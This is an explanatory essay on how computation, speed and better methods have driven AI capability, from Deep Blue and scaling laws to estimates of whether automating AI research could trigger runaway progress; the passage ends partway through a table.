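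The lack of a scale for intelligence does not make anyone safe. Gwern tells a story about two worms in a compost heap who argue over whether much cleverer creatures are possible. The skeptical worm says that every species has its own niche, that solving larger mazes brings diminishing returns, and that nobody has ever shown him such a creature. A week later a developer buys the farm, and a steamroller flattens the heap. The developer did not have to be better than the worms at everything worms do to destroy their home. But people differ from worms in far more than speed, so the story is a warning about capability in general and not evidence that fast machines will be more capable.

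The fast dog is a counterexample only to the claim that any mind becomes more capable if it runs faster. To show that speed never adds capability, critics would have to rule out every system that can use additional steps to learn something new. AlphaGo Zero was already such a system when Chollet wrote his essay. A pocket calculator running at the same speed would have learned nothing in the three days AlphaGo Zero spent training.

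## What has more computation done for AI systems?

AlphaGo Zero learned from the games it played, so more computation made it a better player, though only of Go. AI developers have since used far more computation on systems that handle many kinds of problems. Their results are the best available evidence on speed and capability, but they reflect several changes at once. A developer can run a model on faster chips, use more computation to train it, let it compute for longer before it answers, or adopt a better method. Only running the same model on faster chips changes speed alone, and it hardly affects published scores because most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, do not measure response time.

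### Deep Blue and the Bitter Lesson

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, is the classic example of great speed without generality. Its speed came from 480 special chips that could only analyze chess.

Speed clearly helped the chess program play well. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Even a program that skips every line it can prove irrelevant has to examine about six times as many positions to look one turn further ahead. Doubling the speed therefore lets it look about 0.4 of a turn further, and a millionfold speed-up adds between seven and eight turns. Looking further ahead improves the program's chess moves but does not help it do anything else.

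Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. Before the rematch, IBM's engineers roughly doubled the search speed, redesigned the chips to recognize more features of a position, and had grandmasters help them tune the program. Nobody replayed the match with only one of these changes, so we can't tell how much the extra speed contributed to the result.

Over longer periods, better algorithms have often contributed nearly as much as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarizes Grace's 2013 comparison of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. She advised treating these figures as optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure fields that are improving quickly.

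Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), drew a broader conclusion in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains eventually level off, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

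Sutton's lesson is advice about which methods to choose, and it does not imply that a faster machine is more capable. Deep Blue is an awkward example for him because, although it searched on a huge scale, it relied on thousands of human-selected features to evaluate positions.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much language models gain from more computation. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers score its predictions by their loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent. They found that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute increase, and some of these trends held over a more than ten-millionfold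 range. The width and depth of the network made little difference within a wide range.

In its basic form, the law is:

loss = floor + *k*/*C*ᵅ

Here *C* is the compute used for training, and *k* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Multiplying the compute by a given factor always shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion, but *α* is small, so improvements take a lot of compute. Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute if *α* is 0.154, a value from a 2022 study, and about 1,700 times if it is 0.093, a value from a more recent experiment.

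*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope differs between ranges of experiments, and treats the law as a description of results within a given range, not a universal theorem.

The law contains no term for speed. A computer that runs half as fast for twice as long performs the same operations and produces the same model. But speed determines which training runs are practical. Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train. One RTX 4090 graphics card would need about 190 years to perform them, even if it had enough memory and always ran at its top speed. Developers finish such runs in weeks or months by using thousands of chips at once.

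### Chinchilla

Kaplan and his colleagues had recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of text. Researchers at DeepMind tested that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that the best model they could train with Gopher's compute would be a quarter of Gopher's size and use about four times as much text. They trained that model, Chinchilla.

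Their version of the scaling law separates two causes of loss. In the notation that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also uses, it is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the floor, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model must be trained on less text. The table uses the constants that the DeepMind researchers published.

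| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | about 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla improved on Gopher with about the same compute by training a smaller model on more text. Gopher had too little text for its size, so the additional text lowered the predicted loss more than the smaller size raised it. The net drop was only from 1.99 to 1.94, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.6 to 14.4 percent. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can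 do.

Developers have since moved away from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because each answer then costs less.

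### Where recent gains came from

Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that growth continued until 2030, developers could train such models with about 3,000 times as much compute as they do now.

The effect of compute is easiest to see among models built in the same way. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow treats them as a natural experiment because they came out within eight months and Meta's methods probably changed little in that time. Their benchmark scores rose with compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pre-training, the main stage of training on text, and the Llama trend predicted fairly well how much it would improve.

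*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. By that estimate, it would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, and a score of 90 percent to 95 percent.

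One study attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. Methods that spread through the whole industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute between early 2023 and late 2024, but the compute of the top-scoring models in the study's data grew nearly 5,000-fold. Methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50.

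The frontier figure depends heavily on where the comparison starts. Mertens and his colleagues start with Meta's Llama 2 70B and end with GPT-4.5. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, within their first period. If the comparison started with GPT-4, compute would have grown by a factor of about 10. Given the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, compute would then account for only a little over half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

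Each GPT model used more training compute than the last until GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, attributes this to a change in post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Around September 2024, developers found effective ways to train models to reason at length before answering.

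In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had.

GPT-5 is good evidence that a better method can matter more than a larger training run, but weaker evidence that progress needs less computation, because Epoch AI counted only the final run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including the experiments that led to it, probably took more compute in total.

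### How quickly methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If a model needs a third of the compute that an equally good one needed a year earlier, efficiency has tripled. Recent estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

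*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale, so that models never tested on the same benchmarks can be compared. On this scale, a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

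To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Ho and his colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in a consistent way. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. Among leading models, better methods added 0.297 units a year at a fixed level of compute. Gaining that much through compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute, since *e*^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9.

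This estimate is very sensitive to the slope. A slope of 0.20, from one generation of Llama models, implies a fourfold gain a year, while a slope of 0.12, from another generation, implies a 20-fold gain. A lower slope means that extra compute contributed less to the same overall progress, so better methods must have contributed more. The full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls, using the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

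Matching an existing model's performance is easier than reaching that level first. A small model can learn from a larger one's output, a technique called distillation, and its developer's training costs do not include those of the larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the compute. Extrapolating from a few record-setting models can also give absurd estimates of efficiency gains. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

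### Whether the gains depend on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind that gain. They trained small models, removed or replaced one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because they partly overlapped.

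The exception was the type of network. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time. The Transformer, which replaced them, can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gives a factor of 352. These figures count operations, so they exclude the further time a Transformer saves by running well on parallel chips.

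Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data, together with the smaller changes, brings the total gain to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing, whose benefits grow with compute. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress might have given a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

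If this is right, we cannot, even in principle, assign fixed shares of the credit to more compute and better methods. Part of what earlier studies counted as a steady stream of inventions was one invention becoming more useful as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and his colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever-larger Transformers of one modern design gains 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but makes no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

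The main weakness of their study is its small scale. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 100,000. It also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

A small experiment published in September 2026 supports the view that progress has come more from better training data than from better methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined seven published ways of building and training a model, dating from 2019 to 2025, with seven sets of training text from the same years. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest method to the newest had the same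 effect as using 3.7 times as much.

In the experiment, the two gains together came to a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over six years, rather than the 44 that comes from multiplying the separate gains. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text, because they have little spare capacity. Some of the most valuable work on model design made huge training runs possible, and an experiment on small models cannot measure that benefit.

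| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public designs and data at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | known inventions, at a scale that grows each year, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | leading models, with some post-training | 6 times, within a range of 1 to 50 |
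| MIRI | cheapest model to reach a known level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. There is fairly good evidence that methods are improving quickly, but poor evidence for any particular rate.

### More computation for each answer

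Developers can also increase inference-time compute, the computation that a trained model uses while answering. One way is to let the model attempt a problem many times, which can make a weak ability reliable if the model can recognize a correct solution. For example, a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it within 100 attempts, and almost never fails with 1,000. More attempts do not help if the model has no chance of solving the puzzle on any of them.

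In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on a version of the puzzles that Chollet had introduced with his definition of intelligence. The model scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples for each puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the compute. On average, each tenfold increase in compute added about 5 points. Newer models have since scored higher.

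ARC Prize's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for one model at six levels of reasoning effort, with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the game). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

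| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

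GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the two harnesses were 62.7 and 99.9 percent, and more computation does not appear to explain the difference. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $7,300 less and used a lower effort setting. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent, and the higher-scoring run still cost a third less. On the combinations of game and effort level solved with both harnesses, runs with the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster.

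The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. This gap shows the value of a better way to keep and reuse information. The article also warns against a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two figures come from different tests.

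The effort setting is also a poor measure of total computation. On the Standard harness, the cost of the whole run falls from nearly $50,000 to about $26,000 as effort rises, probably because a model that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer moves. The score mostly rises with effort, though low effort did worse than none. On the Provider Adapter, extra effort could add little because even the lowest score was nearly 97 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's score typically levels off as its thinking time increases.

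ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many actions a player needs, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than speed is. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to remain a clear difference between people and machines, because a brute-force program usually has to explore more. Astra worked out compact rules for each game and planned with them. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote tools such as a maze solver, which it later extended to handle combat and moving guards.

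Astra did useful things in games it had not seen before, with little experience of each game, which is hard to reconcile with the view that computation only repeats old tricks faster. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The result also cannot show how much of this ability came from compute, since Astra also differs from earlier models in its training data and methods.

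### What a clean test would hold fixed

The same problem affects nearly all the historical evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute has grown about 5-fold a year for the largest models, training data about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency between 2-fold and 6-fold. When several causes grow at steady rates, many explanations fit a chart of scores over time equally well. If compute grows 5-fold and efficiency 3-fold, a model's effective compute grows 15-fold, and the scores alone cannot show whether the split was 5 and 3 or 3 and 5. None of these trends isolates the effect of speed, because faster chips, more chips and longer training runs all raise total compute.

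A clean experiment would change one thing at a time:

- To test speed, run the same trained model on faster and slower chips, with the same memory, harness and number of operations. Without a deadline, the scores should be the same apart from chance. With one, the difference shows what speed is worth for that task.
- To test training compute, use the same model design and the same source of text with several budgets. The Llama 3 family comes close to this, although a larger budget usually buys more text as well as a larger model.
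- To test inference-time compute, use one model and one harness, and limit the total number of operations rather than choosing an effort setting. The o3 comparison comes closer to this than the ARC-AGI-3 runs do.
- To test a method, keep compute and data the same, and repeat the comparison at several scales, since an improvement that looks minor in a small model may matter much more in a large one.

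To measure general capability, each experiment would also need many kinds of tasks that none of the models had been trained on. Mertens and his colleagues relied mainly on one multiple-choice exam, and Patel and Han on ten fairly easy tests.

Even a perfect set of experiments would not measure how much faster computers help researchers find new algorithms. Researchers can run a modern algorithm on an old computer and show that it would have worked. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objects that this does not show anyone would have found the algorithm without cheaper computing. People find methods largely by trial and error, and if each trial had cost twice as much, they might never have run some of the important experiments. Moravec made much the same argument in 1976 about researchers who waited two days for each result.

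## Would faster AI researchers set off runaway progress?

Moravec was thinking of human researchers who needed faster machines. If AI systems do the research, the benefit could compound, because each improved AI could then do more research to improve AI further. Good assumed that this loop would end in an explosion. Economists have since worked out what other conditions an explosion would require, and AI companies have begun to publish relevant figures.

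A feedback loop alone is not enough to cause runaway progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that chip design has long had one, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. They think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the research instead of only assisting with it.

Most of the recent work is about whether better software could set off runaway progress without more chips or human researchers. New chips depend on factories that take years to build, but a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once.

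### The growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI, this is often algorithmic efficiency.
- d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is rising.
- *R* is the amount of research effort, whether people or machines supply it.
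- *δ* is a constant that sets how productive research is to begin with.
- *λ* measures how well extra researchers add up. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work.
- *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If it is zero, a fixed team can improve the technology by the same percentage every year.

If *β* is above zero, a fixed team's percentage gains shrink as the technology improves, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found this pattern in many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

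If AI systems do all the research, and better software lets the same chips run proportionally more of them, *R* rises in step with *A*. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows too. Progress accelerates if the ratio *λ*/*β*, called the return to research effort or *r*, is above 1.

The table shows one case below the threshold, one at it, and one above it. In all three, *λ* is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

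| | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research effort, *r* | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every column, including the one with runaway progress. Whether progress runs away depends on how quickly they get harder to find, so evidence that they do is not enough to rule it out.

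In the chip industry, for example, density doubled about 20 times over 40 years while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, a return of nearly 5. Progress would have accelerated if denser chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, but they did not. The effort that Bloom and his colleagues measured also includes spending on equipment, which a software-only loop could not increase.

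For AI software, Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90 percent range extends below 1, in one case to 0.38.

Averaging the central estimates gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

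That *λ* looks too high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although the usual assumption is that they get in one another's way. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

The data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who had published papers in each field, and their data cover a period when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from more compute, which would make their estimate of *r* too high. But most such estimates leave out gains from post-training, which would make them too low.

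Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also concluded that the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create much better ones within months, even without more computing power.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that runaway improvement begins at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. A mediocre machine could be above the boundary, and a brilliant one could be below it if the next improvement were hard enough to find.

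### The steps that do not speed up

The table assumes that AI does every research task. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much the remaining tasks can matter. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 percent of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.8 hours, but the other 20 hours are unchanged. The project takes 20.8 hours, so it runs about 4.8 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never run more than 5 times faster. In general:

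overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the work that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. If the AI in the example becomes ten times faster again, the overall speed-up rises only from 4.8 to 4.98. If it instead stays at the same speed but learns to do half of the remaining work, the overall speed-up rises to 9.2. Once an AI researcher is fast, learning to do more kinds of tasks speeds up the overall work far more than getting even faster does.

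Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built this distinction into the growth equation. He objects that the standard version lets more researchers substitute for more capable ones, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. He proves that progress runs away only if both improve fast enough, and that neither can substitute for the other.

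Gains from efficiency alone have a ceiling. If AI can do 80 percent of the tasks and extra work on one task never makes up for too little on another, the ceiling is Amdahl's factor of 5. Tadepalli assumes that extra work can partly make up for a shortfall elsewhere. For example, a team with too little time to think about which test is best might run many quick ones instead. With the value he uses for how easily tasks replace one another, the ceiling rises to about 62.

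Capability alone would not set off runaway progress either, though for a different reason. If a company's chips can supply only as much labor as its human staff, an AI that can do every task merely doubles the workforce, because the same chips have to be spread across more tasks.

Other steps take time no matter how able the researcher is. Chan and colleagues identify training runs, which can last three months or more, as the most important of these. Ord showed that a true singularity requires rounds of improvement to keep getting shorter, and they cannot do so as long as each one needs a training run. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

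Faster AI researchers may set off a spurt of progress instead of a runaway. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that can improve only one of two algorithms that a system needs. If each algorithm accounts for half of the computation, making one a thousand times more efficient only about halves the total. Some kinds of improvement also have low limits. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its efficiency.

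### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a larger workforce may have to wait for chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research combines labor and experiments with equal weight, and labor grows 1,000-fold while the compute for experiments stays fixed.

- If the elasticity is 2, the inputs are good substitutes, and research output grows about 266-fold.
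- If it is 1, output grows about 32-fold.
- If it is ½, the inputs are complements, which means that each needs the other, and output does not quite double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and labor are substitutes in their baseline estimate, but complements in one that accounts for how large the leading models have become.

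The two versions differ over how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small experiments show what will work in a large model, researchers can run many of them in place of large ones. But if each experiment has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest training run, a company whose runs grow tenfold needs ten times the compute for the same number of experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. Nobody has established whether they do. The scaling laws show that some results from very small models carry over to larger ones, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

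Epoch AI argued that if the inputs are complements, any acceleration will last only until computing power holds it back. It said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, but noted that such complementarities are common elsewhere in the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this argument to answer it. Evidence from other industries is a reasonable starting point when there is nothing better, but weak evidence about a workforce that could grow a thousandfold.

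The elasticity may also change over time. In an online comment, Whitfill suggested that if it fell, progress might explode for a while and then fizzle out. Even an accurate estimate from today's laboratories could therefore be of little use for predicting what happens later.

Gundlach's finding that the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale is another reason to doubt runaway progress. If new methods help only in ever-larger training runs, a loop with fixed computing power will eventually stall. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but suggest that researchers may have found such methods because their budgets were growing. Researchers with fixed budgets would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

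### What developers and laboratories have measured

Studies of software developers find large gains in activity and smaller gains in finished products. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent.

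Amdahl's law is one possible explanation for the gap. If coding was a little over a third of the work, and programmers now code 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, releases would rise by 30 percent. This check is rough, because the 180 percent increase is the top of the measured range and neither the number of releases nor the number of pull requests measures whether the software got better.

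Research is harder to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that the agents were better at carrying out experiments than at producing research that experts would accept.

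METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared AI agents with people on a task with a clear score. Volunteers have been competing to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1 percent improvement. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version to start from and a budget of $10,000 each.

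The agents made only small contributions. They found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than human progress did. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. Once the robot has picked every apple within its reach, it needs a longer arm to get more, and running it faster doesn't help. However, NanoGPT was a demanding test because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

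AI companies have better access to evidence about their own research, but they also choose what to publish. All the figures in the next table are self-reported. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues cite most of them, and the last comes from a chart described by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | share of approved code written by AI | low single digits to over 80 percent, January 2025 to May 2026 |
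| Anthropic | lines of code merged per engineer per day | about 8-fold, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | share of AI research that its model Claude "led" | 1 to 26 percent, March to August 2026 |
| Anthropic | engineers' own estimate of their productivity gain | about 4-fold, spring 2026 |
| OpenAI | share of research compute spent on running internal coding models | 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |
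| OpenAI | AI spending per day by the median researcher | near zero to about $600, February to August 2026 |

These figures show how quickly companies have adopted AI, but none of them measures how fast research is advancing. Lines of code measure effort, not results, and the two OpenAI figures are costs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people wrote the code themselves until 2023, then pasted in short pieces from chatbots, and in 2025 agents began to write and edit whole files.

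Anthropic counts research as "led" by Claude when people supervise it only at a high level, and it used its own models to rate the work. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress, which is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. If that share took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would run only about 1.35 times faster. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work in no time.

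Productivity estimates vary widely as well. A 2025 METR study found that AI made experienced programmers slower. In its 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The gains are probably growing, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely too high.

There is some evidence that AI is also getting better at deciding what to try. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made better choices than the researchers half the time, and one tested in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This is again the company's own test, but if the result holds up, AI may be gaining the judgment that critics expect to remain a bottleneck.

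### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop today. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is more than 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of benchmark results;
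- the gain in points when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which they estimate at 6.5.

For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold between the two, as Anthropic's engineers reported for a model from about the same time as Opus 4.8, each point raised it by about 9 percent. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

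This suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough, but the result is fragile. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still only triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The same data, at 9 percent, would then put the loop just above the threshold. Runaway progress would be less likely if the productivity gain is exaggerated or research effort grows faster.

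The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. AI may have added almost nothing early in 2025, so the latest models may add more than 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli's calculation, from late October 2026, does not settle the question. He estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for runaway progress. He measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR has found that this length doubles every four to seven months.

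| | Best estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Return from capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
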